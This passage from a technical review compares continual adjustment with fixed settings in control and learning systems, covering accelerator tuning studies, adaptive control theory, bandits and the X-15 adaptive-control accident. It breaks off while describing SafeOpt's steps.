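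They list four sources of change after deployment. Three are forms of drift, caused by the agent's own actions, outside events or a revised goal. The fourth is novelty, meaning situations that were absent from training, including rare disasters that the agent had in effect treated as impossible.

Constant adjustment can work better than fixed settings even in a world that never changes. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton, Koop and Silver, who showed this for agents that observe only part of their situation. A small agent of this kind can do better by adapting to the part of the world it is currently in than by seeking one compromise for the whole world.

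Their own experiment is a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint. The agent must raise a rod upright and keep it there by choosing among seven torques, and it loses reward for tilt, speed and effort. Rust enters the equations as a braking term −b_t ω, where ω is the rod's angular velocity and b_t grows roughly with the square of time, plus noise. One agent learned throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps, without resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its decision rule and ran the copy with learning switched off.

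Without rust, the frozen copies eventually did as well as the agent that kept learning. With rust, they fell behind because they had learned to push against a looser joint. The learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Behdin and colleagues show the results as curves without average scores, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

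The experiment isolates the effect of drift well, since rust is the only difference between the two worlds. It is a weaker guide to what an engineer should do. The researchers tried only one interval between copies, and more frequent copying might have kept up with the rust. The experiment also ran in simulation, where a wrong torque does no damage. And if an engineer could measure the friction, a table of settings indexed by it might have worked just as well.

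The general argument also has a gap. It relies on a definition under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. But an engineer has a particular algorithm and noisy scores, and that algorithm may do worse than a fixed setting. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this, citing evidence that RMSProp and Adam, two standard methods for training neural networks, are unsuited to adapting the step size even in a simple continual problem.

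They suggest that practitioners ask whether the system still receives a score after deployment, whether its performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. They conclude that a fixed setting gives up performance if all three answers are yes. These questions are sensible, but they leave out the cost of continual adjustment.

### How well the replies to objections hold up

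One objection to adjustment in operation is that engineers can test a fixed system exhaustively and catalogue its failures before anyone uses it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system is no safer, since it will either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks. However, test results go out of date much faster for a system that changes every hour than for a fixed one, and they do not consider retesting a fixed setting every few months. They also advise keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves, so even a continual system depends on something already tested. The objection is stronger where the law limits changes after approval.

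Another objection is that periodic retraining already adapts the agent. Some advocates of continual learning accept that retraining is a legitimate way to learn, and that it can even count as continual if the agent triggers it itself. They object to having people trigger it, because the timing of updates then depends on what those people know. This matters for a robot exploring another planet. For most systems, though, a monitor that starts retraining when performance drops would largely address this concern without permanent exploration. The remaining disagreement is about how often to update, which is mostly a question of the resources that updates require.

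They concede the most about missing or late feedback. A robot vacuum cleaner can be surrounded by instruments in a factory, but in a home the feedback is sporadic at best, and a failing sensor can supply misleading data. An agent may still learn from late rewards by using its estimates of how promising each situation is, but it has nothing to learn from if it gets no reward at all. The argument therefore applies only to systems with a reliable signal. Even the signals they call reliable, such as click-through rates and revenue, are proxies.

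Behdin and colleagues argue that varied training gives an agent a faster start but cannot prepare it for conditions outside that training. They are answering another objection, that varied enough training makes later learning unnecessary. A comparison on a particle accelerator gives some evidence on this question.

### Learning beforehand or during the task

*Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of tuning ARES, a research accelerator in Hamburg. The task was to set five magnets so that an electron beam reached a screen with a chosen position and size. The score was the average error in the beam's position and size along both axes. The screen was accurate to about 20 micrometres.

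The first method used a small neural network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning. The network takes in the measured beam, the current magnet settings and the target, and returns a change for each magnet. The second method, Bayesian optimisation, started every task with five random trials and no earlier data. The study was published as *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

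In 300 simulated tasks, the median final error was 4 micrometres for the trained network and 45 for Bayesian optimisation. On the real accelerator, the medians were 24 and 44. The network won 13 of the 22 real tasks, which is not far from an even split, although it had only 50 steps per task and Bayesian optimisation had 75. The network was clearly faster in the real tasks where a method came within 40 micrometres of the target, taking a median of 12 steps to get there, compared with 45 for Bayesian optimisation.

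The success rates depend heavily on the threshold. In the 2023 version, a real task counted as a success if the error fell below 20 micrometres. The network succeeded in 41 per cent of tasks and Bayesian optimisation in 10 per cent. The published version raised the threshold to 40 micrometres, and the rates rose to 55 and 45 per cent. The researchers had also centred the beam before each day's measurements, because Bayesian optimisation could otherwise take a very long time to find a useful signal.

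The 2023 version also describes simulations in which something went wrong or changed. The table gives the mean error in micrometres after 80 steps.

| Condition | Trained network | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 73 |
| Incoming beam changes suddenly at step 40 | 18 | 350 |
| Incoming beam drifts steadily | 80 | 250 |
| One magnet fails before the start | 40 | 45 |
| One magnet fails during the run | 16 | 50 |

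Bayesian optimisation did badly after a change in the beam because its surrogate model still relied on scores from before the change. The researchers could not add the incoming beam to the model as a context because they had no way to measure it on the real machine. Kaiser and colleagues note that some versions of Bayesian optimisation allow for drift, but they did not include one.

The network adapted during operation even though its weights stayed frozen. It kept correcting the magnets because its training had included many different beams and misalignments, which is a reason to vary the training. It is less clear how the network would cope with beams far outside its training range, although it did handle the failed magnet, which its training had never included.

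All this took a lot of preparation. Training ran for 6 million simulated steps, and engineers had to design the reward and the random variations for this particular task. Many earlier networks had done well in simulation, but some of them did not work at all on the real machine. Bayesian optimisation needed far less work, and 100 samples from a similar earlier task made it faster. If the earlier task was too different, the optimisation started well but then settled on poorer settings.

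Kaiser and colleagues recommend the trained network for tasks that operators repeat often on a stable machine, where speed and accuracy justify the preparation. They recommend Bayesian optimisation for new machines, tasks that come up only a few times, and setups likely to change substantially.

Their measurements also show that returning to earlier settings can fail to reproduce the earlier result exactly. After each search, the software returned the magnets to the best settings found, but the error differed from its earlier value by a median of 11 micrometres and by as much as 42. This was partly because a magnet's iron core keeps some magnetisation from previous settings.

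A follow-up, *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language* (Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler, 2025), tested describing the task to a language model in ordinary words, which takes almost no preparation. In nine simulated trials per method, the mean error after 50 steps was 962 micrometres for the best language model, GPT 4 Turbo, compared with 100 for Bayesian optimisation, 16 for the trained network and 1,967 for doing nothing. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't show how current ones would compare.

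### A radio network and two newer accelerator studies

*FORLORN* (Edvardsen, Spreemann and Van den Abeele, 2022) compares an offline search with a trained agent for tuning the power of each base station in a simulated 4G network with three stations and 12 users. When the stations transmit at equal power, a cluster of users may all connect to the same one and leave the others' capacity unused. The offline search ran 125 trials for each of six arrangements of users. The agent made its adjustments during operation, and could raise or lower one station's power by 0.3 decibels ten times a second.

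While the users stood still, the agent roughly matched the offline results, with some variation between runs. It readjusted when they moved, whereas the offline search would have had to restart for each new arrangement. Here too, most of the effort came before operation. A search over the agent's own learning settings took about 20 million steps, and the agent then trained for 1 million more. The study used only simulation, and Edvardsen and colleagues leave open whether such an agent could be deployed directly in a real network.

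Newer work on accelerators tends to combine the options. Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, tuned part of an accelerator at TRIUMF, a Canadian laboratory where operators often switch between kinds of ion. Eight magnets focus the beam and six steer it. A physical model calculates the focusing magnets' settings for each beam within seconds, so it works like a table of settings computed on demand. The steering magnets have to correct for misalignments and stray fields that the model cannot predict, so Bayesian optimisation searches for those six settings on the live machine.

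They compared this with a live search over all 14 settings, using three kinds of beam and six runs per method for each. The mixed approach took an average of 25 to 29 trials, depending on the beam, and between 94.6 and 98.5 per cent of the beam got through. The full search took 120 to 174 trials, and for one of the beams only 4.7 per cent got through. A smaller search space explains much of the difference. The trial counts also leave out the long work of building the model. Its software goes back to 1984, and errors in the description of the focusing magnets had previously ruled this approach out.

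In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos compared tuning methods with a baseline of leaving the settings alone. They simulated an accelerator with eight adjustable settings and 88 others that drifted up and down, and scored each method by the share of particles that reached the end. One method, extremum seeking, keeps every adjustable setting oscillating slightly and moves it in whichever direction improves the score. A hybrid began with Bayesian optimisation, then switched to extremum seeking.

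| Method | Average share of particles (%) | Share in the worst 1% of readings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Settings left alone | 76.6 | 73.9 |
| Bayesian optimisation with limited steps | 80.7 | 75.1 |
| Extremum seeking | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Hybrid with limited steps | 81.7 | 75.1 |

Every method that adjusted the settings beat the fixed ones on average. But in its worst case, extremum seeking did worse than leaving the settings unchanged, because it first moved them in the wrong direction. The ranking of the methods also depends on drift. In the Hamburg simulations without drift, extremum seeking had a median error of 81 micrometres, compared with 45 for Bayesian optimisation. Under drift at Los Alamos, extremum seeking did better, even though the version of Bayesian optimisation used there gave less weight to old data.

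Leon and colleagues then ran the hybrid six times on the real accelerator, where it reduced beam losses by about 25 per cent from the starting level. They did not run the machine with unchanged settings for comparison, so drift may account for part of the reduction.

The six runs started from different sets of earlier data. Losses during the Bayesian stage peaked about 6 per cent above the starting level with one week of operating records, and 23 per cent above it with three months of records. Leon and colleagues conclude that records older than a week do more harm than good on this machine. That is plausible, but they tested each choice of data only once.

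### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show roughly when retuning pays. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from a real system. Suppose that each round of retuning costs C, including the tests, and restores the best performance. Afterwards the daily loss grows by d per day, so that t days later the agent is losing dt a day. Over T days the losses add up to dT²/2. Dividing by T and adding the cost of the round gives an average daily cost of

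C/T + dT/2

Retuning often makes the first term large, and retuning seldom makes the second term large. The slope, −C/T² + d/2, is zero at

T = √(2C/d)

and the cost at that interval is √(2Cd) a day. With C = 100 and d = 2, the best interval is 10 days, and the cost is 10 + 10 = 20 a day. Continual adjustment pays only if its exploration, its errors and the extra monitoring together cost less than that.

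The exact interval does not matter much. Retuning every 5 days or every 20 days costs 25 a day, a quarter more than the best schedule. The cost of a round, C, matters more. If better automation cuts C to 25, the best interval falls to 5 days and the cost to 10 a day, so continual adjustment must cost half as much as before to compete. Faster drift makes it easier for continual adjustment to compete, because with C back at 100 and d = 8, even the best schedule costs 40 a day.

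An engineer can use the same model to judge when a fixed setting is good enough. Retuning once, halfway through L days of use, avoids a loss of dL²/4 but adds a loss of C, so it is worthwhile only if L exceeds 2√(C/d), which is about 14 days with the original numbers. The engineer rarely knows d beforehand, but can estimate it by leaving the setting alone for a while and recording how quickly the score declines.

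The model fails when change is abrupt, because the loss no longer grows steadily from zero. Suppose a supplier changes a component the day after retuning, adding 50 to the daily loss. By the next scheduled round, nine days later, the extra loss is 450, although the model predicts a total of only 200 for the whole ten-day cycle. A monitor that detects the change within a day and starts a new round limits the added loss to 50, plus 100 for retuning. If the same change happens on the ninth day, waiting a day for the scheduled round adds only 50, so no fixed interval suits both cases.

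Continual adjustment does not reliably solve this either. The engine needs scores from the new conditions before it can respond, and until then old scores can mislead it, as they did in the Hamburg simulations after the beam changed. A temporary change is even harder to handle. If the extra loss of 50 a day lasts only two days, ignoring it costs 100, while retuning costs 100 and tuning back costs another 100. When such events recur and a sensor can detect them, a stored setting is usually the cheapest option. If a single bad day could destroy the machine or injure someone, the engineer needs to limit the worst case rather than minimise the average daily cost.

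## Continuous adjustment of a few parameters

Continuous adjustment requires a rule that turns new measurements into parameter changes while the agent works. Adaptive control suits machines whose ideal response the engineer can specify, such as how quickly an aircraft should follow the stick. Extremum seeking needs only a score for performance, and bandit methods choose from a short list of preset settings.

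### Adaptive control

In the classic form of adaptive control, the engineer writes a reference model, a simple equation for the desired response. The controller runs this model alongside the real machine and gives both the same command r. The error e = y − y_m is the difference between the machine's output and the model's, and the controller adjusts its parameters to bring e to zero.

Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the first widely known rule for doing so, the MIT rule, to work by Whitaker and colleagues in 1958. It treats e²/2 as a cost and moves each parameter downhill:

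dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

The sensitivity ∂e/∂θ is the change in the error per unit change in θ, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the output is too high and a larger θ would raise it further, the error and the sensitivity are both positive, so θ falls.

The trouble is that a machine takes time to respond, so the error reflects the parameter's past values as well as its present one. Take a machine that obeys

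d²y/dt² + dy/dt + y = θr

with a reference model that is the same equation at θ = 1. The sensitivity then equals y_m, as long as θ changes slowly. Once y_m has settled at a constant command r, putting the rule into the equation gives

d³e/dt³ + d²e/dt² + de/dt + γr²e = 0

The error dies away only if γr² is less than 1. With γ = 0.5, the system settles after a command of 1, where γr² is 0.5, but the oscillations grow after a command of 1.5, where γr² is 1.125. Testing the controller only with small commands would not have revealed this instability.

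In the 1960s several researchers therefore began with a stability proof and derived the update rule from it. They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero only when all the errors are zero and that never increases as the system runs. Take the simpler machine dy/dt = −y + kθr, where k is positive but unknown, and the reference model dy_m/dt = −y_m + r. The correct parameter is θ* = 1/k. A suitable function is

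V = e²/2 + k(θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

and its rate of change works out as

dV/dt = −e² + k(θ − θ*)(er + (1/γ) dθ/dt)

The engineer does not know k or θ*, but can make the last bracket zero by choosing dθ/dt = −γer. This leaves −e², so V can never rise, whatever the values of γ and r. The new rule is much like the MIT rule, but it multiplies the error by the command itself instead of a delayed version of it, which removes the lag that caused the instability. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule in effect used only part of a Lyapunov function, because its cost function contains the output error but not the parameter error.

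The proof shows that e goes to zero but not that θ reaches θ*. It also assumes that the machine obeys a first-order equation.

Self-tuning regulators take a less direct route. They estimate the machine's own parameters and then calculate the controller as if the estimates were exact. A common estimator is recursive least squares, which corrects the estimate after every measurement. For a machine that obeys y = bu, with b unknown, the steps are

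L = Pu/(λ + Pu²)

b̂ ← b̂ + L(y − b̂u)

P ← (1 − Lu)P/λ

P measures the uncertainty of the estimate b̂, and λ is a forgetting factor, equal to 1 or slightly less. Suppose the true value of b is 2, the input u is always 1, and the estimator starts from b̂ = 1, P = 1 and λ = 1. The first measurement moves the estimate to 1.5 and the second to 1.67, and the steps get smaller as P falls. Setting λ to 0.95 reduces the weight of old measurements by 5 per cent at each step, which lets the estimate follow drift in b.

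Neither approach reacts quickly to a sudden large change. One extension, which Annaswamy and Fradkov date to 1997, runs several models of the machine in parallel. The controller switches to the model that currently predicts best and then fine-tunes it. This works much like a table of settings, but for cases where no sensor can measure the condition directly.

### Extremum seeking

Many agents have no reference model, only a score. Extremum seeking estimates the slope of the score by moving the parameter back and forth a little and checking whether the score moves with it. Let θ̂ be the current best guess. The engine applies

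θ = θ̂ + a sin ωt

and updates the guess by

dθ̂/dt = −c J(θ) sin ωt

For a small amplitude a, the score is approximately J(θ̂) + a J′(θ̂) sin ωt, where J′ is the slope. Multiplying by sin ωt and averaging over one full oscillation removes the first term, because a sine averages to zero. In the second term sin² ωt averages to one half. The averaged motion is therefore

dθ̂/dt = −(ca/2) J′(θ̂)

which is steady movement downhill, although nobody has supplied a formula for J.

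A two-sided version runs separate trials above and below the current value of θ. Suppose the engine is trying to minimize J = (θ − 3)², starting from θ = 0 with a probe of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. It tries 0.1 and −0.1 and gets scores of 8.41 and 9.61. The slope estimate is (8.41 − 9.61)/0.2 = −6, so θ moves to 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The next two trials, at 0.7 and 0.5, score 5.29 and 6.25. The slope estimate is now −4.8, so θ moves to 1.08. Each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3.

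Noise makes it harder to choose the probe size. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe of 0.1 gives a slope estimate with a standard deviation of about 3.5, more than half the true slope at the start. A probe of 0.5 reduces this to 0.7. But the probing never stops, and at the optimum it adds the square of the probe size to the average cost, so the larger probe adds 0.25 and the smaller one adds 0.01.

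When tuning several parameters, the engine gives each its own frequency. The product of two sines of different frequencies averages to zero, so the engine can separate each parameter's effect on a single score. This let accelerator operators at Los Alamos adjust eight settings at once.

### Bandits for a short list of settings

Sometimes the choice is among a few settings that engineers have already tested, with no meaningful gradient between them. This is called a bandit problem, after the example of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Annaswamy and Fradkov classify it as a form of adaptive control in which the engine starts from a probability distribution over the unknown parameters.

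The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward that the engine loses by not using the best setting from the start:

R(T) = Tμ* − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here a_t is the setting used in trial t, μ(a) is the average reward of setting a, and μ* is the highest such average. Suppose a warehouse robot has two grip strengths, which succeed in 90 and 80 per cent of attempts. Alternating between them for 1,000 attempts has a regret of 50 successes. If the robot instead tries each 20 times and then uses the more successful one for the remaining 960 attempts, it loses two successes in testing, but about one time in five it picks the worse grip and loses 96 more. The expected regret is about 20.

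Thompson sampling avoids this all-or-nothing decision. For each setting, the engine keeps a probability distribution over its success rate. Before every trial, it draws one random value from each distribution, uses the setting with the highest draw, and updates that setting's distribution with the result. If every success rate is equally plausible at first, and grip A has succeeded once while grip B is untried, the engine picks B with probability one third. After eight straight successes for A, that probability is one tenth. The engine explores less as evidence accumulates, and if the success rates stay constant, the regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

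The same fading does harm under drift. Suppose A has succeeded in 900 of 1,000 attempts when a change of packaging cuts its success rate to 50 per cent, while B still succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A's average falls slowly, taking about 333 more attempts to drop below 80 per cent. If the engine instead multiplies all its old counts by 0.98 before adding each new result, the total weight of the evidence can never exceed 50 attempts, and A's average drops below 80 per cent after about 15. The drawback is that the engine's estimates never become certain, so it occasionally tries the worse grip even when nothing changes.

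Bandit methods also assume that a choice affects only its own trial. If a health app sends too many messages today, its user may be less responsive tomorrow, and a plain bandit would wrongly attribute the drop to tomorrow's setting.

### Slow probes, informative signals and small steps

Any engine that adjusts an agent in operation has to wait long enough for the effect of a change to show in the score. In extremum seeking, a delay shifts the score's oscillation by some angle φ, which multiplies the averaged slope by cos φ. If the score arrives one second late, a probe that takes 20 seconds per oscillation loses only 5 per cent of the slope. With a four-second oscillation, the engine gets no slope information. With a three-second oscillation, cos φ is −0.5, so the engine moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Bandit trials also have to allow for delay, because otherwise the after-effects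 of one setting can count towards the score of the next.

The signals must also contain enough information to identify the parameters. Suppose an engine estimates both numbers in y = θ₁ + θ₂u while u stays at 1. The data determine the sum of the two and nothing more, and a thousand further measurements would not help. If u alternates between 0 and 2, the engine can separate them. The general condition is persistent excitation:

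(1/T) Σ φφᵀ ≥ αI, with α > 0

In this formula, φ lists the signals that multiply the parameters (here 1 and u), and the sum runs over every window of T measurements. The condition requires the signals to vary in as many independent ways as there are parameters.

This requirement conflicts with good operation, since a well-run plant is mostly quiet. Forgetting makes the conflict worse because the least-squares estimator still divides P by λ at each step when u is zero, even though it gets no new information. With λ = 0.95, P grows about 169-fold in 100 quiet steps, and the next noisy measurement can move the estimate far from the true value. Engineers either stop updating during quiet periods or add a small test signal.

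Finally, the step size must be small enough that the updates still converge after the system drifts. On J = (θ − 3)², each update multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − 2s, where s is the step size. A step size of 0.6 gives a factor of −0.2, so θ converges. If drift doubles the curvature of the cost, the factor becomes −1.4, and each update overshoots by more than the last.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

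By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that adaptive control systems could be stable. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that small departures from the proofs' assumptions could make these systems unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov treat the MIT paper as the point when the field recognised that neither the gradient rules nor the Lyapunov rules were robust to disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, the parts of a machine's behaviour that the designer's equations leave out.

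In a small example, the designer believes that the machine obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants it to follow dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. The control law is u = cr − Ky, with both c and K adjustable, and the correct values are c = 1.5 and K = 1. The real machine also has a well-damped lag that most engineers would ignore, with a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second.

The extra lag hardly matters at low frequencies. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 oscillations a second, the two lags add up to 180 degrees, so the machine's output moves in the opposite direction to its input. The output is about 17 times smaller than the input at this frequency, so the loop becomes unstable if K exceeds about 17. That seems a comfortable margin, since the correct value of K is 1.

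Rohrs and colleagues simulated a command that included an oscillation at this frequency. The reference model's output lags the oscillation by 79 degrees, while the real machine's output lags it by 180 degrees under any stable pair of gains. No adjustment can remove the resulting error, so the update law keeps changing the gains, and K rises until the loop becomes unstable.

Their other case, a constant command with a small oscillating disturbance in the measured output, is harder to dismiss as perverse. A constant command requires only that the output settle at the right level, which happens whenever c = 0.5 + K. K = 1 with c = 1.5 satisfies this, and so does K = 10 with c = 10.5. The data do not distinguish between these pairs, which is a failure of persistent excitation. The law changes K in proportion to e × y. The disturbance appears in both factors, so the product contains its square,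 which has a positive average. K therefore creeps upwards while the output looks fine, until K passes 17 and the system suddenly oscillates out of control.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy. The first keeps the update law but requires persistently exciting commands. In the second case, slow variations in the command would have made it possible to distinguish K = 1 from K = 10. The other kind of remedy changes the update law. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance. Projection keeps each gain within fixed limits. Leakage pulls the gains back towards a safe value, so if the disturbance pushes K up at a rate of 0.1 and leakage pulls it down at a rate of 0.05K, K settles near 2. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare these changes to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large weights.

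These replies work, but they require the engineer to know something about the size of the disturbance or the speed of the missing dynamics. Adaptive control was attractive partly because it seemed to need little prior knowledge. The guarantees are also weaker, since the signals stay bounded and the errors stay in proportion to the disturbances, but the error is no longer guaranteed to vanish.

### The X-15 accident

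Fifteen years before that paper, an adaptive controller contributed to a death. The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It flew from thin air into near-vacuum and back within minutes, a range of conditions that was hard for any fixed set of gains to handle. Engineers fitted the third of the three aircraft with an adaptive controller, the MH-96.

The MH-96 followed a reference model, which in pitch was a half-second lag, by keeping its gain as high as possible. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the loop that moved the control surfaces was on the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillations near that loop's natural frequency, and the system lowered the gain when they were stronger than a preset level and raised it when they were weaker.

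The strength of the oscillation was an indirect measure of how close the system was to instability, and other things could affect it. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (Thompson and Welsh, 1970) described errors in both directions. Turbulence or electrical noise could add oscillations within the filter's range and push the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics, mask the oscillation, and let the gain climb too high.

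The system's record was otherwise good. It had two lasting failures in 65 flights, and it coped when engineers coated one tail surface with half an inch of experimental material. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain systems outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, and rated it about the same in other phases of flight. There had been warnings, though. According to NASA, the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll on two flights because pitch commands had used up all the available movement of the shared tail surfaces.

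On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc and sent noise through the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The experiment had caused no trouble on lower flights. Its designers did not know that its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage component (NASA, 2015).

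The noise repeatedly drove the adaptive gains down. Thompson and Welsh point out that this would have mattered little in the atmosphere. But the system also used its average gain to control the small rockets that steer the aircraft where there is almost no air. It armed them when the average gain rose to 90 per cent of the maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60 per cent. The reduced gains therefore kept the rockets off most of the time above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this.

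Adams switched to a separate manual control for the rockets. He probably misread an attitude display that had two modes, and he steered further off course. The aircraft was at right angles to its flight path by 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin. Ground controllers had evidence of malfunctions, but 36 seconds before he reported the spin they told him he was in "real good shape".

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then the gains had reached their maximum, because the large motions and commands had masked the oscillation that would normally have reduced them. Seven seconds later the tail surfaces entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size, and swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation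 began.

### What the investigations established

The engineering accounts agree that the adaptive system made the aircraft harder to control near the top of the climb and produced the oscillation that destroyed it, although the system did not start the chain of failures. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from that oscillation. They think the flight could very probably have been recovered if ground control had aborted it, and that disengaging the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation. Thompson and Welsh list other design choices that contributed, including slow actuators and the shared surfaces, but conclude that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such compromises.

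*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), treats the electrical, control and instrument failures together because they also influenced the pilot's decisions.

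Shorter accounts of the accident tend to give only one cause. A brief NASA history page correctly says that the adaptive system set off the final oscillation, but gives it no role in the loss of control before the spin. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* focuses on the pilot's vertigo and reports that the accident board recommended screening pilots for vertigo and showing the aircraft's heading in the control room. Barshi and colleagues describe the board's point about disorientation as speculation, and found no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams's flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

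Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky gave a more technical account in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and dived. It completed the same manoeuvre when they used a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof that allows for saturated actuators. They concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

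The simulation does not support such a broad conclusion. Thompson and Welsh describe noise that lowered the gains and disarmed the steering rockets, a different fault from a weakened tail surface. Dydek and colleagues state that no recorded data from the crash were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published plots of the aircraft's attitude, gain and actuator movements. The model used by Dydek and colleagues also could not reproduce the recovery from the spin, after which the fatal oscillation began. Their study does show that a newer design can handle one severe fault that their version of the old design could not.

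NASA drew a more cautious lesson, and for its Space Launch System rocket, engineers kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive layer. According to NASA, this layer makes the controller more responsive when the tracking error is excessive and less responsive when it detects unwanted oscillation. The engineers tied the design to classical stability margins and in 2013 tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated launch trajectories. For the X-15 review, analysts combined simulation with describing functions, an old pencil-and-paper technique that predicts when a saturating system will oscillate. Jeb Orr, the review's flight-control specialist, doubted that simulation alone would have revealed the fault.

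### Current practice

In recent research, learning mostly happens before operation. A 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues compares ten families of learning-based control. It lists offline data as the source for all four families that fit a model of the machine for the controller to use. It mentions a possible online update only for data-driven predictive control, which plans directly from recorded inputs and outputs. That method also requires the data to pass a rank test, which is another form of persistent excitation. The tutorial grew out of one conference series, with 182 papers since 2016, so it reflects research interests better than what factories and airlines use.

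In the same comparison, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a decision rule without a model of the machine. A controller tuned by Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, inherits the properties of the structure the engineer chose. When parameters are adjusted during operation, good behaviour is likewise easier to guarantee if the engine can change only a few values inside a well-understood structure.

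Recent systems that adjust themselves during operation mostly follow this pattern. One drone from 2026 adjusts 100 values in a much larger network. Another from the same year chooses from a finite library of gains, much as a bandit algorithm chooses from a short list.

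## Testing new settings safely on a running system

An engine that chooses from a library of tested gains never has to fly with untested gains, but it can't find a setting better than those in the library. To do that, it has to try settings whose performance is unknown. Plain Bayesian optimisation often picks the most uncertain of these, and on a machine in service one of them may cause a crash.

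*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes a drone with two gains, each adjustable between −0.6 and 0.1. With both gains at their starting value of −0.4, the drone flew poorly but was stable. An ordinary optimiser would have first set both gains to 0.1, where the surrogate model was most uncertain, making the drone unstable on the first trial.

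### Crashes with a known cost

The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a failure would do. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, distinguish tasks in which no trial can be allowed to fail, such as adjusting a patient's treatment, from tasks in which a crash is only an unsuccessful run. In the second kind, a few crashes can be worthwhile because bolder exploration may lead to a better final setting.

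Engineers handle tolerable failures with a crash constraint. Each episode reports whether it succeeded, and it returns a score only if it did. The optimiser then looks for the setting with the best expected score among those that satisfy

Pr(success with θ) > α

Crashes are hard to avoid when a crashed trial gives no score to learn from. Besides the fixed penalties and pessimistic predictions already described, Stenger and colleagues list classifiers, which predict from past trials whether a new setting will cause a crash. Using a classifier means training another model, which has its own settings.

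In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) use a simpler method for tuning by human comparison. They define a crash as any unwanted behaviour that may require a reset but leaves the system recoverable. When the user reports a crash, the software adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that did not crash. On synthetic problems where about half of the settings counted as crashes, this cut crashes from 30 to 11 per 100 trials and slightly improved final performance.

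They also tested the method on hardware. Three people each tuned two timing values for a small drone's backflip over 15 trials, with two or three crashes per person. A trial took a median of 75 seconds if the drone crashed and 25 seconds if it did not. At those rates, 15 trials with three crashes take 525 seconds, enough time for 21 trials without a crash. A method that never crashes would therefore save time only if its caution cost fewer than six extra trials. (This ignores wear on the drone.)

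On a motor-driven pendulum, 4 of 20 swing-ups failed when crash reports were used, compared with 8 of 20 without them. With a small weight attached to the pendulum, 6 failed with the reports and 8 without. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 trials, so the difference may be partly luck.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

If a failure could injure someone or destroy the machine, there is no sensible penalty to put into such a calculation. For this case, Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt in 2015, an algorithm that tries a setting only if the evidence so far makes it very likely to perform acceptably. The version by Berkenkamp and colleagues is easier to follow because it works directly from the surrogate model's predictions. In both versions J is a reward, so higher is better.

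The engineer supplies a starting setting known to be safe and a threshold, J_min, for the lowest acceptable performance. A limit on performance also guards against instability, since an unstable controller usually scores far worse than a stable one if the episode is long enough. For every setting, the surrogate model's mean μ and standard deviation σ give a lower and an upper bound:

l(θ) = μ(θ) − βσ(θ)

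u(θ) = μ(θ) + βσ(θ)

Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2. Before each trial, the optimiser goes through these steps:

1. Form the safe set, which contains every setting with a lower bound of at least J_min.
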